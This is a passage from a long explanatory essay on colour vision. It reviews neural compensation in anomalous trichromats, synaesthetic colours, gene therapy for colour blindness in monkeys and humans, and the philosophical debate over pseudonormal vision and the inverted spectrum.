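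In V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, the anomalous group responded more weakly to the red-green patterns. In V2 and V3, the next areas, the two groups' responses were indistinguishable. The researchers calculated how much stronger each person's responses were than the thresholds predicted. The average gain in V1 was 2.9, which was not reliably different from no gain. It was 6.4 in V2 and 7.8 in V3. A gain of about 7 would fully make up for the loss.

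Learned colour words are an unlikely explanation, because in the second experiment participants were watching a stream of black and white digits for particular combinations, such as a white 3. The researchers also scanned a protanope, who showed no consistent response to the red-green patterns, as expected if the patterns acted only through the red-green signal. The location of the amplifier is less certain. Three of the seven anomalous participants had V1 responses close to normal, and the scanner may mostly have picked up the signals entering V1 and missed amplification in those leaving it. An equal response in V2 also doesn't guarantee an equally vivid experience, since nobody knows how activity there relates to the way colours look.

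A behavioural test gave a smaller estimate. Watching a strong red-green flicker for two minutes makes people worse at detecting faint reds and greens, and stronger flicker has a larger effect. If the flicker looks weaker to anomalous trichromats, it should affect them less. Basim, Goddard and colleagues measured this in 15 normal and 15 anomalous trichromats (*Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies*, 2025). They also tested normal trichromats with the colours weakened by factors of up to 15, to see what results to expect without compensation.

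After the flicker, normal trichromats' thresholds rose 2.5-fold, and deuteranomalous people's rose 1.7-fold. The effect was larger than the weakened colours predicted in all ten deuteranomalous participants, so the flicker was stronger for them than their thresholds implied. The effect was slightly smaller than predicted in four of the five protanomalous participants, which suggests little or no compensation. The fifth had one of the largest effects in the study.

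Two other experiments used similar indirect measures. Boehm, Bosten and MacLeod (2021) measured how well people could distinguish similar shades of a strong red or green. This is harder than telling a faint red from white, because responses level off as colours get stronger. Anomalous trichromats did even worse than their threshold losses predicted, as though the strong colours had already brought their responses close to their maximum. Robinson, Bosten and MacLeod, in *Nonlinear cortical encoding of color predicts enhanced McCollough effects in anomalous trichromats*, studied a long-lasting after-effect in which black and white stripes look tinted after a person has looked at coloured ones. Partial amplification, greater for strong colours than for weak ones, explained the results best.

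It is unclear why compensation is incomplete. The nerve cells that carry L − M signals from the eye also carry information about lightness, so they cannot be tuned for colour alone. Emery and colleagues also suggest that, because L and M cones seem to differ only in their pigments, the brain may have to work out which cones are which from their responses to everyday scenes. That becomes harder as the pigments become more alike, and any cones it sorts wrongly would weaken the red-green signal. The gain may still be adjustable in adults, since *Adaptive Changes in Color Vision from Long-Term Filter Usage* (Werner, Marsh-Armstrong and Knoblauch, 2020) found stronger colour responses in anomalous trichromats after long use of filter glasses.

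### Where compensation is weak or absent

People who see reds and greens faintly can be expected to call many pale reds and greens "grey". Basim, Ishaq and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Achromatic loci in normal and anomalous trichromats* by having participants class 121 colours as white or grey or as one of eight hues. The anomalous trichromats' thresholds were 3 to 20 times as high as normal. Without compensation, someone whose threshold is five times normal should have a grey region about five times the normal size.

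The ten deuteranomalous participants all had smaller grey regions than predicted, and these grew little even when thresholds were 20 times normal. The five protanomalous participants had much larger regions, which covered most of the test colours for some of them, although their thresholds were no worse on average. Basim and colleagues cannot explain the difference. It may be due to the small sample, since in theory the two conditions should allow the same compensation, and other studies have found little difference between them.

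The clearest negative result comes from reaction times. Vanston and colleagues' anomalous participants reacted to red-green squares as slowly as their thresholds predicted, or more slowly. Müller, Cavonius and Mollon (1991) also found no compensation in the reaction times of two deuteranomalous people. Reaction times may depend on signals that have not yet been amplified.

In *Task-Dependent Compensation in Anomalous Trichromacy*, Basim, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found these differences between tasks again when the same 17 anomalous and 15 normal trichromats did all the tasks. This makes it less likely that the differences came from testing different people with different colours. Compensation was strongest when people picked the best examples of hues or compared contrasts, weaker for the after-effects of flicker and weakest for reaction times. It varied widely between individuals, and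 the size of a person's threshold loss did not predict it.

The evidence for some real amplification is good, because the after-effects and the brain imaging agree with the judgements of appearance. But it comes from small groups, and Michael Webster's laboratory in Nevada was involved in most of the experiments, some of which shared participants.

### Alike in strength, different in detail

If these results are right, a deuteranomalous man can be several times worse than a normal trichromat at telling reds apart, yet see a ripe tomato as almost equally vivid. A poor score on a colour test is therefore weak evidence that a person sees colours as pale.

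Their experiences cannot be alike for every shade, because lights A and D look different to the trichromat but the deuteranomalous man cannot reliably tell them apart. If amplified noise is the cause, a given red might also look slightly different to him from one moment to the next. The evidence on this is mixed. A 1982 study found that anomalous trichromats gave noisier judgements of colour differences, but Emery and colleagues found their hue percentages as consistent as anyone else's.

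Anomalous vision differs from normal vision in which lights match, not only in how strong colours look. A deuteranomalous person needs more green than usual in a mixture of red and green light to match yellow, so a mixture that looks right to a normal trichromat looks too red to them. Some lights that match for normal trichromats look different to deuteranomalous people, because their unusual pigment responds to them unequally. In *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers* (2005), Bosten, Robinson and colleagues showed that deuteranomalous men see differences along a colour dimension that people with normal colour vision cannot see.

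The measurements of strength are also relative. They compare a person's reds and greens with the same person's blues, yellows or greys, so comparing people assumes that those look equally strong to everyone. This may be false for greys. Vanston and colleagues' anomalous participants detected fainter differences in lightness than the normal group, and Knoblauch and colleagues found unusually steep responses to lightness contrast as well as to colour. If grey patterns look stronger to anomalous trichromats, they will need more colour to match those patterns, and the matching experiment will have underestimated how vivid their reds are. Even a perfect measure of relative strength would not show which hue a person sees, because two people could see equally vivid but different colours in a tomato.

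## Can red be experienced without red-green signals from the eye?

Amplification can strengthen a weak red-green signal, but a protanope or deuteranope has nothing to amplify, because L − M is always zero. Even so, a dichromat's brain might be able to produce an experience of red if something other than the eye triggered it. Imagine two people who have never experienced red. One grew up in a place with no red objects and lacks only the occasion, which a ripe tomato would supply. The other was born without the parts of the brain that colour experience needs, and so lacks the capacity. Dichromats lack the usual occasion, but colour-matching tests cannot show whether their brains also lack the capacity.

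Researchers could investigate this question by looking for colour-blind people whose colour experiences start inside the brain, or by giving the eye the missing pigment. If a new colour appeared as soon as the pigment did, the brain probably already had the capacity to experience it. If the colour appeared only after treatment in infancy, the brain probably needs early cone signals to develop that capacity. Studying people with one colour-blind eye wouldn't answer the question, because their brains have always received red-green signals from the other eye.

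### Numbers in "Martian colours"

In synaesthesia, one kind of stimulus regularly brings on a second, unrelated sensation. For some synaesthetes, every number or letter has its own colour, even in black print. Ramachandran and Hubbard (2001), in *Synaesthesia*, describe a synaesthete with defective colour vision who said that numbers appeared to him in colours he could never see in the real world, which he called "Martian colours".

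The brain area that recognises the shapes of numerals lies next to V4, an area that processes colour. Ramachandran and Hubbard suggest that synaesthetes have extra connections between the two, so that a numeral activates colour cells directly. If V4's colour machinery is largely innate, a colour-blind person has it too, and numerals could activate cells that signals from the eye never reach. On this account, the man had a capacity to experience certain colours that only his synaesthesia activated.

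However, he had an S-cone deficiency and found it hard to tell purples from blues. The colours he was missing were not red and green, so his case can support a claim about red only by analogy. Discover's *Martian Colors* describes a man who could distinguish only a very narrow range of wavelengths, which makes his defect sound much larger.

The evidence that the colours were new to him is his own statement. Ramachandran and Hubbard ran their experiments on two other synaesthetes, JC and ER. In one, a screen full of 2s contained a hidden shape, such as a triangle, made of 5s. In a plain computer font the two digits are mirror images, so most people struggle to find the shape. JC and ER did significantly better, as expected if the 5s looked red to them and the 2s green. The colours also disappeared when a numeral was more than 11 degrees from the centre of gaze, although the numeral was still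 easy to read. These results suggest that some synaesthetic colours behave like colours that people see, but they don't show that synaesthetes can experience a hue they have never seen with their eyes.

Other researchers dispute even the first conclusion. *Synaesthetic colours do not camouflage form in visual search*, as its title implies, challenges the claim that these colours affect vision as real ones do. The experiment in *Exploring the functional nature of synaesthetic colour* used binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different image and what the person sees switches between them. Synaesthetic and real colours had different kinds of effect on what people saw next. Weiss, Greenlee and Volberg, in *Gray Bananas and a Red Letter A*, describe growing support for the idea that the colours belong to a synaesthete's concept of a letter.

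Ramachandran and Hubbard thought the Martian colours ruled out one such explanation, that synaesthetes remember coloured letters from childhood, because nobody can remember a colour they have never seen. Childhood learning does matter in some cases, and Witthoft and Winawer (2006), in *Synesthetic Colors Determined by Having Colored Refrigerator Magnets in Childhood*, traced the colours of a woman known as AED to a set of magnetic letters. The colour-blind man could have learned his colours too, if they were exaggerated versions of blues and purples that he saw faintly. He had trouble telling these colours apart, but that doesn't mean he had never seen either of them.

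The colours may also have seemed strange for reasons unrelated to his eyes. In *The Phenomenology of Synaesthesia* (2003), Ramachandran and Hubbard report that synaesthetes with ordinary colour vision sometimes see "Martian" colours too. They think this happens because activity in V4 skips the earlier stages of processing, and they infer that the quality of a colour depends on the whole pattern of activity, including those early stages. If they are right, the man's Martian colours were probably not the purples that other people see. His experience would show that a brain can produce unfamiliar colours, but not that it can produce the particular colours that colour-blindness keeps a person from seeing.

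The colour scientist Paul Centore offers a related speculation in the Hue Angles column *Red Like You've Never Seen It Before* (2015). Real lights nearly always stimulate more than one type of cone, but a signal that arose inside the brain could correspond to a response from L cones alone. The person might then see a purer red than any light can produce. If so, this would explain how someone with three working cone types could see a new colour without gaining a new dimension of colour.

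Experimenters later studied R, a 20-year-old synaesthete with red-green colour-blindness. People, pictures and words all gave him colours. He named the colours that about 500 pictures gave him, and when he did this again 30 days later, 98 per cent of his answers agreed. His colours also slowed him down when he had to identify a patch of a different colour, so they clearly arose automatically. When the experimenters asked him to find the nearest match to his colours on a computer screen, he chose ordinary reds, greens, yellows and browns, and he matched one of his "greens" to a patch that was almost black. Since he could find something like his colours on a screen, there is no reason to think that any of them was a hue beyond his ordinary vision.

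IFLScience reports the first recorded case of synaesthesia in a person blind from birth, who associates numbers and letters with textures. We would expect this if synaesthesia draws on qualities a person has already experienced through their senses, although one case is weak evidence.

Dreams, drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain might also produce colours without signals from the eye. Ramachandran and Hubbard mention that LSD users often report synaesthesia, and they examined a man who became completely blind at 40 and a few years later began to see flashes of light when something touched him. He had been able to see for decades, so his brain was producing a familiar kind of experience. A dichromat who dreamed of an unfamiliar colour would have nothing to compare it to, and so could not know whether it was the colour that trichromats see in a tomato.

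### Working cones and no colour

In cerebral achromatopsia, brain damage removes colour experience while the cones still work. In 1987 Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman described a painter who could not see colours after a truck hit his car. Before the accident he had experienced colours when he heard musical notes, and he lost these too. For a time, letters and numbers looked to him "like Greek or Hebrew".

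The most useful detail is that he also lost the colours he experienced when hearing music. These did not depend on signals from his cones, so the accident must have damaged something that they and ordinary colour vision both needed. Ramachandran and Hubbard suggest that it destroyed a single region, but a blow to the head can easily injure several neighbouring ones.

The painter's case shows that some part of the brain is necessary for colour experience, but not that this part can produce red by itself, especially in someone whose brain has never received a red-green signal. The painter had seen colours all his life, and his colour area had developed accordingly. The case therefore doesn't establish that a dichromat with a healthy colour area needs only a way to activate it.

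### A third pigment for adult monkeys

Mice normally have two cone pigments. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs and colleagues reported that mice engineered to make a human cone pigment could distinguish colours that ordinary mice confuse. Mice have no trichromatic relatives from which they could have inherited special circuits for red and green, so their brains must be able to use an extra type of cone without such circuits. But these mice had carried the gene since conception, so the experiment left open whether an adult brain that had developed without the extra pigment could do the same.

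Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues tested this with squirrel monkeys (*Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, 2009). In this species some females are trichromats, but all males are red-green colour-blind. The researchers put the human gene for L pigment into a virus and injected the virus under the retinas of two adults that had no L pigment. Afterwards, about 15 to 36 per cent of the M cones made both pigments.

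The monkeys had already learned a colour test in which they got juice for touching a patch of coloured dots among grey dots on a screen. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could find the patch only by its colour. The researchers weakened the colour until a monkey found the patch only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Before treatment, both monkeys easily found blue and yellow patches but never found patches of a particular blue-green or red-violet, the two hues that such dichromats see as grey. They took the test with all 16 hues three times over more than a year and did not improve.

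About 20 weeks after the injections, both monkeys began to find the blue-green and red-violet patches. They needed a colour strength of about 0.08 in the test's units, compared with less than 0.03 for a trichromatic female. The improvement was still there more than two years later.

An increase in sensitivity to red light could have moved the monkeys' neutral point to another wavelength and left them dichromats. So the researchers tested them on other blue-greens that would have looked grey to any kind of red-green dichromat. Both monkeys could see all of them. The surgery was not responsible for the improvement either. Three monkeys that had received fewer virus particles, with a faulty version of the gene, showed no change in their retinas, and the one whose colour vision the researchers tested was no better after a year.

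Mancuso and colleagues argue, mainly from the timing, that the brain did not need to rewire itself. When they used the same kind of virus to carry a gene for a fluorescent protein, the glow first appeared at 9 weeks and increased until about 24 weeks. The monkeys' colour vision improved over the same period. If the brain had needed months to build new circuits, the improvement should have come later. But the pigment built up gradually, so a delay of a few weeks would not have been visible, and there were only two monkeys.

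### How old circuits could carry a new signal

Jay Neitz, who led the monkey research with Maureen Neitz, offers an explanation that requires no new connections. A dichromatic monkey already has blue-yellow cells, which compare S cones with M cones. After treatment, some of these cells receive input from cones with both pigments, while others still receive it from ordinary M cones, so there are now two kinds.

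With the numbers from the first section, a monkey without L pigment has a blue-yellow signal of 2M − S, which is zero for white (40, 40, 80). Suppose a treated cone's response, T, is the average of what L and M cones would give. Some blue-yellow cells now compute 2T − S.

| Light | L, M, S | T | Cells with untreated cones (2M − S) | Cells with treated cones (2T − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40, 40, 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
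| Blue-green | 20, 40, 80 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| Red-violet | 60, 40, 80 | 50 | 0 | +20 |

Before treatment, the cells gave a signal of zero for all three lights, so the monkey could not tell them apart. Afterwards, the untreated cells still gave zero for all three, but the treated cells gave a different signal for each.

In *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, Peli (2020) doubts that the monkeys became trichromats. He repeats Cornelissen and Brenner's objection that the researchers tested only whether the monkeys could tell red from grey and green from grey, not red from green. This objection is wrong for the colours that matter most, because Mancuso and colleagues also showed the blue-green patch on a red-violet background, and the monkeys found it. Peli also suspects that a monkey could compare how a patch looked through treated and untreated parts of the retina, much as a colour-blind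 driver can look at a traffic light through a red strip on a pair of glasses. The monkeys might have done this, but the treated region was about 80 degrees across, so they would have had to look some 40 degrees away from the patch.

His remaining objection is harder to answer. The experiment does not show that the monkeys' brains stopped treating the altered cones as ordinary M cones.

### Does a new ability mean a new colour?

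Mancuso and colleagues write of the monkeys' newly acquired "green" and "red" percepts, but later say that nobody can know whether the animals have "new internal sensations of red and green". The second statement is more careful. To infer a new quality of experience from the monkeys' behaviour, we have to assume that the patch and its background look different to the monkey, and that the difference is a new hue.

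The first assumption is reasonable but not certain. As the first section explained, some patients with cerebral achromatopsia can make out a shape without seeing its hue, so detection does not always involve colour experience. But the treated monkeys had healthy brains and found the patches in much the same way as they found blue and yellow ones, which they presumably saw in colour.

The second assumption is weaker, and Neitz's explanation shows why. Suppose the rest of the monkey's brain kept treating both kinds of cell as blue-yellow cells. The blue-green patch would look grey with a scattering of blue, because the signal of −20 is in the blue direction. The red-violet patch would look grey with a scattering of yellow. The monkey could distinguish both patches from grey, and from each other, by their new patterns of grey, blue and yellow, without experiencing any new colour.

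Alternatively, the brain may have learned to compare the two kinds of cell and gained a new opponent channel and a new hue as it did so. The thresholds would be the same in either case. *Plasticity in perception* likewise notes that it is uncertain whether the monkeys were using existing pathways or recalibrating them, and that nobody knows how an added receptor changes the experience of colour.

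The experiment is therefore good evidence that an adult dichromat's brain can use a red-green signal, but it doesn't do much to show whether that brain can experience red. If the monkeys did see a new hue, the speed of the change suggests that their brains already had the capacity to experience it. To find out whether they did, researchers need subjects who can describe what they see.

### People who gained cone signals

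People with achromatopsia have become the first such subjects. Most of them have a fault in one of two genes, CNGA3 or CNGB3, which cones need to respond to light. Gene therapy supplies a working copy of the gene, again in a virus that surgeons inject under the retina. Successful treatment would make these people's cones work for the first time.

After gene therapy for achromatopsia, some cone signals seem to reach the brain. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* (2022), researchers scanned the brains of four children aged 10 to 15 before and after treatment, while they viewed patterns that only cones can detect. Two of the children showed new, orderly activity in the visual cortex and became better at seeing the patterns. Untreated people with achromatopsia showed no such activity.

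McKyton and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied how four patients with achromatopsia saw colour after receiving a working CNGA3 gene in one eye. None reported a dramatic change, and standard clinical tests found no sign of colour vision. But all four said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different after the treatment. According to Drug Discovery News, one told McKyton that red looked "like it's on a different level from the screen".

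McKyton and colleagues compared the patients' two eyes to check whether red things had simply become lighter or darker. The patients judged the lightness of colours much the same with either eye, and their judgements fitted a model based on rods alone. But they could detect a coloured patch only with the treated eye. They were slow to find it among other patches, so the difference did not stand out to them as red does to a trichromat.

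ScienceAlert gives a possible reason why red was special. These patients rely on their rods, whose signals may mask the new signals from the cones. But rods hardly respond to long wavelengths, so patients may be able to notice the cone signals in red light.

These reports are better evidence of a new quality than the monkeys could provide, because the patients could compare the treated eye with the untreated one, and they described a difference that they did not call brightness. But the quality does not seem to be red as trichromats know it. Red words also seem to Broackes to come forward from the page, but they look red to him as well. McKyton's patients had only the odd sense of a different level, without a range of hues.

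The patients' results do not show that adults who have never seen colour lack the capacity for it. The treated cones may have sent only weak signals, and the patients' brains had spent a lifetime without any cone signals, whereas the monkeys already had two working types of cone and cells that compared their signals. According to Medical Xpress (2023), changes in the visual cortex after long deprivation may partly explain the results. When McKyton's patients were tested one to three years after treatment, there was little sign that their brains had learned to process colour better.

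Larger trials have not produced clearer results. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* (2024) lists five registered trials. In one, six of the 23 participants, who all had a faulty CNGB3 gene, showed some improvement in colour vision, though 21 scored better on quality-of-life questionnaires. *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy* (2025) concludes that this trial showed no consistent sign of benefit and that two company trials did not meaningfully improve sharpness of vision or tolerance of light. An academic trial did better on some measures of cone function. It was probably the one in *Safety and Vision Outcomes of Subretinal Gene Therapy Targeting Cone Photoreceptors* (2020), whose nine patients had some improvement in vision.

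Red-green dichromats would be more informative, because their cones are healthy and their blue-yellow circuits are already in use, as the monkeys' were. According to Aleccia's *A shot in the eye* (2015), the Neitzes licensed a treatment to a Californian company that year and hoped that a single injection into the eye would be enough. *Dyschromatopsia* (2024) still found no effective treatment for red-green colour-blindness. In *Gene therapy rescues cone function in an all-cone retina mouse model* (2026), researchers restored pigment to mouse cones that had a mutation also found in people, but mice cannot describe what they see.

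A dichromat treated in only one eye could give better evidence. This person could look at a tomato with each eye in turn and say whether the treated eye showed a hue unlike any yellow, blue or grey, or just a speckled mixture of those.

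## Swapped colours: pseudonormal vision and the inverted spectrum

The differences in colour vision described so far all show up in some test. Philosophers have long imagined one that never would. A ripe tomato might look to one person as a cucumber looks to another, although both call the tomato red and sort every object in the same way. This is usually called spectrum inversion, a misleading name because only the experiences are swapped. In 1974 a model of how men inherit colour-blindness led to the prediction that about one man in 700 is like this.

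### From Locke's marigold to Block's surgery

Alex Byrne's *Inverted Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised 2025), credits John Locke with the first explicit version of the inverted spectrum. In 1689 Locke supposed that a violet gives one man the idea that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Each man would have learned "blue" and "yellow" from the flowers and would use the words correctly. Neither could find out, "because one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body". Locke thought people's ideas are probably alike, but he didn't give his reasons and considered the question of little use. Nicolas Malebranche had come close some fifteen years earlier. He wrote that some people see an object as yellow with one eye and as green or blue with the other, and that if they had been born with only one eye they would never have suspected anything.

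In the twentieth century the case became an argument against functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it the experience it is, whatever the state is made of. On this view, seeing red is being in a state that tomatoes and blood usually cause, and that usually leads people to call things red, to judge them more like orange than like green, and so on. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor put the argument forward in 1972:

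1. Two people could be in states with the same causal role while a tomato looks red to one of them and green to the other.
2. If functionalism is true, people in states with the same causal role have the same experience.
3. So functionalism is false.

The argument depends on its first premise, and identical behaviour is not enough to establish it. Functionalists accept that two people who behave alike may have different mental states, as long as some of the causes and effects inside them also differ.

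Sydney Shoemaker, in 1982, and later Block tried to support the premise by starting with a change in one person, who could notice it. The philosopher Peter Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, sets out Block's version, in which a patient chooses to have surgery that swaps red and green:

1. Before the operation, the patient sees colours normally.
2. The next day, strawberries look the way limes used to look, and the patient notices at once.
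3. Over many years, the patient learns to call strawberries "red" again without effort, but remembers that they used to look different.
4. Ten years later, the patient loses all memory of the operation and of how things looked before it. The patient now talks and acts as before the surgery, although strawberries still look the way limes used to.

If someone can end up like this, Shoemaker reasoned, someone else could be like this from birth.

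Daniel Dennett and others doubt that the colours stay swapped through the later stages. A patient who has forgotten the change notices nothing wrong, so the colours may have swapped back. Even before the amnesia, the patient might be misremembering. But forgetting how strawberries used to look doesn't normally change how they look now, so Dennett's doubt is strongest if the colours swapped back earlier, while the patient was relearning the words. Nothing in the story rules that out, since the patient's memory is the only evidence against it.

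Block and Fodor also relied on the fact that we can describe an inversion without contradiction, but that does not make it possible. It took research to discover that gold has atomic number 79, so we can describe gold with a different number without contradiction, yet on the usual view gold could not have had one. If a coherent story were enough, critics could refute functionalism more simply by imagining someone with the same causal organisation as a normal person but no experience at all. Byrne points out in his entry that inversion would deserve special attention if it were biologically possible, because we understand real human beings better than imaginary ones.

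### Two gene variants in one man

T. P. Piantanida's 1974 model seemed to provide a biological basis for swapped colours. It attributed red-green dichromacy to two gene variants, one that puts M pigment into the L cones and one that puts L pigment into the M cones. According to *Present concepts on the genetics of congenital deficiencies of color vision*, the accepted theory of its time was that these defects have separate locations on the X chromosome. If so, one chromosome can carry both variants.

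| M pigment in L cones? | L pigment in M cones? | L cones contain | M cones contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | L pigment | M pigment | normal trichromat |
| yes | no | M pigment | M pigment | protanope |
| no | yes | L pigment | L pigment | deuteranope |
| yes | yes | M pigment | L pigment | pseudonormal |

A man with both variants has all three pigments, but his L cones contain the M pigment and his M cones contain the L pigment. Vision scientists call this hypothetical condition pseudonormal vision. In the first section's example, light A gives a normal trichromat L, M and S cone responses of 60, 30 and 5. The pseudonormal man's L cones respond at 30 and his M cones at 60. If his nerves still subtract the M cones' response from the L cones' response, his red-green signal is −30 instead of 30. His yellow-blue signal stays at 85 and his lightness signal is also unchanged,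 because both depend on the sum of the L and M responses.

The man would accept the same colour matches as other trichromats, because he has the same pigments. He would read the Ishihara figures correctly and set the anomaloscope as they do. Robert Boynton wrote in his 1979 textbook that the reversal of red and green in such a person would be "difficult, if not impossible, to prove".

Piantanida estimated that about 14 men in 10,000 are pseudonormal. If the variants occur independently, we can multiply their frequencies from the first section to see where this number could come from. Zhu's figures for dichromats, 1.0 and 1.1 per cent, give only about one man in 10,000. Adding the anomalous trichromats raises the figures to 2.0 and 6.0 per cent, and the product to 12 in 10,000. Piantanida's estimate therefore seems to include the milder variants, and only about one in ten of these men would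 have a complete exchange of pigments. The rest would have pigments that had only partly shifted, and many of them would probably do badly on colour tests.

Later genetic findings suggest that a complete exchange is even rarer. Many dichromats have only one pigment gene, so they have no second pigment to exchange. A pseudonormal man would need two altered genes on one chromosome, each making roughly the pigment the other normally makes. Nobody has identified such a man, and ordinary colour tests could not detect one.

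### Nida-Rümelin's argument

The hypothesis appeared mainly in chapters on the inheritance of colour-blindness, which philosophers tended to skip, until Martine Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, used it against functionalism. Her case that a pseudonormal man would be inverted runs as follows:

1. In red-green dichromats, the L and M cones contain the same pigment, which may be either the L or the M pigment.
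2. The gene variants that cause these two conditions can occur together, and the L and M pigments then change places.
3. The exchange alters how the cones respond to light, but not how the cones affect the opponent channels.
4. So a light that gives other people a red-green signal of a certain size gives this man a signal of the same size with the opposite sign.
5. In everyone, a positive red-green signal produces a sensation of red, and a negative one produces a sensation of green.
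6. So red things look green to this man, and green things look red.

Nida-Rümelin's argument does not require such men to exist. She proposes that a philosophical theory should not imply that a hypothesis colour scientists seriously consider is incoherent or false. She allows that strong philosophical reasons could sometimes override this rule, but a theory that breaks it starts at a disadvantage.

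The rule is a problem for anyone who holds that "seeing red" simply means being in a state with certain causes and effects. Suppose the pseudonormal man reacted to colours exactly as other people do, even in the most careful experiments. On this theory of meaning, it would then make no sense to say that tomatoes look green to him. Whether he would react the same way depends on whether red and green sensations have different innate effects, for example on emotion, that learning cannot override. Nida-Rümelin argues that only research can answer that, so the meaning of a word should not settle it in advance.

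Other functionalists leave it to science to discover the causal role of seeing red. They might say that a positive red-green signal is the one that occurs when L cones respond more than M cones. But then they have to say what makes a cone an L cone. They cannot define it by the light it responds to, because colour scientists would still call it an L cone if it contained M pigment. Nida-Rümelin concedes that the two signals might have different roles later in the brain's processing.

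A functionalist could respond by defining cones by their pigment. The pseudonormal man's "M cones" would then be L cones, his red-green signal for a tomato would count as positive, and tomatoes would look red to him. Nida-Rümelin answers with a man whose pigments swap in adulthood. He would surely report that tomatoes had turned green, but on the new definition his signal for a tomato is positive both before and after the swap, so tomatoes should look the same to him. She adds that the new definition would make the same physical brain state a sensation of red in one person and of green in another. The only difference would be in how light had caused that state, and the brain has no access to that.

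The adult's case shows that we can't work out how things look from the pigments alone. It is less helpful for understanding someone born with exchanged pigments, whose brain has never received any other kind of signal.

### Ross's reply

Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, accepts that pigments could be exchanged but denies that this would swap red and green. He objects to the fifth premise, which assumes phenomenal internalism, the view that the state of the nervous system alone determines how a colour looks. On the rival view, phenomenal externalism, the quality of an experience also depends on the external property that the experience registers.

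On Ross's rival account, the red of a tomato is a physical property of the tomato. A positive signal registers it in most people and a negative signal registers it in the pseudonormal man, so he and they both see red. In the same way, two gauges can both register heat even if one needle swings right as it gets hotter and the other swings left.

According to a further note by Ross in the same year, Nida-Rümelin replied that an externalist must provide an alternative scientific theory of colour vision, and that colour scientists clearly take the felt qualities of colour experience to be internal. Ross answered that he accepts the opponent-process theory as it stands, and that scientists can share an assumption without having tested it. Ross is right that colour science has not established the fifth premise. Experiments link positive signals with reports of red among people whose cones and nerves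 have the usual arrangement. Nobody has compared these people with people in whom the arrangement is reversed, and if anyone did, both groups would presumably say "red".

Block's "Inverted Earth" thought experiment raises a difficulty for externalism too. On this planet the sky is yellow and grass is red, and the inhabitants use "blue" for yellow and "green" for red. Kidnappers take someone there asleep and fit lenses that swap the colours back. On waking, the traveller notices no difference, because the yellow sky produces the same brain state as the blue sky did at home. Block argues that after fifty years the traveller's words and perceptions come to represent the local colours, so the state that used to represent blue now represents yellow. If the quality of an experience depended on what it represents, the sky would gradually have come to look yellow, with no relevant change in the brain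 and without the traveller noticing.

According to Ross, Fred Dretske's version of externalism avoids this result because it holds that evolution determines what a colour experience represents, so a long stay on another planet does not change it. But this seems to undermine the reply to Nida-Rümelin. If positive red-green signals evolved to register red, the pseudonormal man, whose positive signals come from grass, sees grass as red. To say that tomatoes look red to him, an externalist has to appeal to the causes of his signals during his own life, which is the kind of theory Inverted Earth was designed to challenge.

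Externalists also disagree with the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, who cited pseudonormal vision in 1999 as a reason to think that red-green inversion really occurs. Erik Myin objected in *Beyond intrinsicness and dazzling blacks* (1999) that inversion makes no sense on a realistic conception of colour. Palmer argued against externalism in his response, *On qualia, relations, and structure in color experience* (1999). Neither could appeal to an experiment to decide the matter.

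### Are L and M cones wired differently?

The third premise of Nida-Rümelin's argument assumes that each cone is an L cone or an M cone whatever pigment it contains, and that its connections to the red-green channel depend on which type it is. One scientific objection, which does not rely on externalism, is that the connections may depend on the pigment instead. If so, swapping the pigments would not reverse the signals in that channel.

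A simplified nerve cell shows how this could work. Near the centre of gaze, many retinal cells receive their main input from a single cone and subtract the average response of its neighbours. Suppose half the neighbours contain L pigment and half contain M pigment, so that their average response to light A is 45. If the central cone contains L pigment, the cell's signal is 60 − 45 = 15. If it contains M pigment, the signal is 30 − 45 = −15. The wiring is the same in both cases, and the cell compares L with M only because the pigments differ. In the 1990s several groups of vision scientists, including Kathy Mullen and Frederick Kingdom, found evidence for unselective wiring of this kind.

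On this account, exchanging the pigments changes the sign of every such cell. But L and M cones are scattered irregularly across the retina, so the exchange produces another irregular scatter. The pseudonormal man is then a normal trichromat whose L cones are where his M cones would have been.

The brain still has to use the two groups of cells differently, and there are several ways in which it might learn or inherit the difference:

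- **A permanent label.** Some chemical marker, independent of pigment, tells later cells which cones are L cones. A man with exchanged pigments would then have reversed signals, as Nida-Rümelin supposes. But L and M cones seem to differ only in their pigments.
- **Learning from responses.** The brain sorts cells by how they respond to everyday scenes, as Emery and colleagues suggested in connection with anomalous trichromats. The pseudonormal man's brain would receive the usual patterns and sort them in the usual way, so there would be no reason to expect an inversion.
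- **Chance.** The brain separates the two groups, but which group comes to produce red sensations is an accident of development. Inversion could then occur among people with ordinary pigments in ordinary places, and the genetics of colour-blindness would have nothing to do with it.

There is no direct evidence for the last of these. Experiments on mice and squirrel monkeys that gained a third pigment give some support to learning rather than a permanent label, because the animals' nervous systems used the new pigment although none of their cones had developed as a separate type for it.

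The same possibilities suggest that the adult whose pigments suddenly change places may not be a good guide to someone born with the exchange. The adult's brain may already have learned what each cell's signal means, in which case tomatoes would look green at first, whereas a baby born with the exchange would have no earlier learning to undo.

These findings explain why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* calls actual red-green inversion from colour-blindness genes unlikely. Byrne adds that vision scientists took the possibility seriously, which should still give some philosophers pause. Scientists could understand the hypothesis well enough to find evidence against it, and this supports Nida-Rümelin's objection to theories on which inversion is meaningless. It gives weaker support to the claim that inversion is possible, because a coherent hypothesis can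 turn out to describe something impossible.

The evidence about wiring also bears on what we can know about other people's colour experiences. In *Normal, pseudonormal, and color-blind vision* (1999), Nida-Rümelin accepts that we cannot be certain how colours look to another person, and that some differences may be undetectable. But she argues that scientific knowledge can still justify beliefs about other people's experiences. If a man has exchanged pigments but his brain sorted its signals in the usual way, we have a reason to think that tomatoes look red to him. That reason is only as strong as the assumption that the same brain processes produce the same experiences.

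### The lopsided shape of colour space

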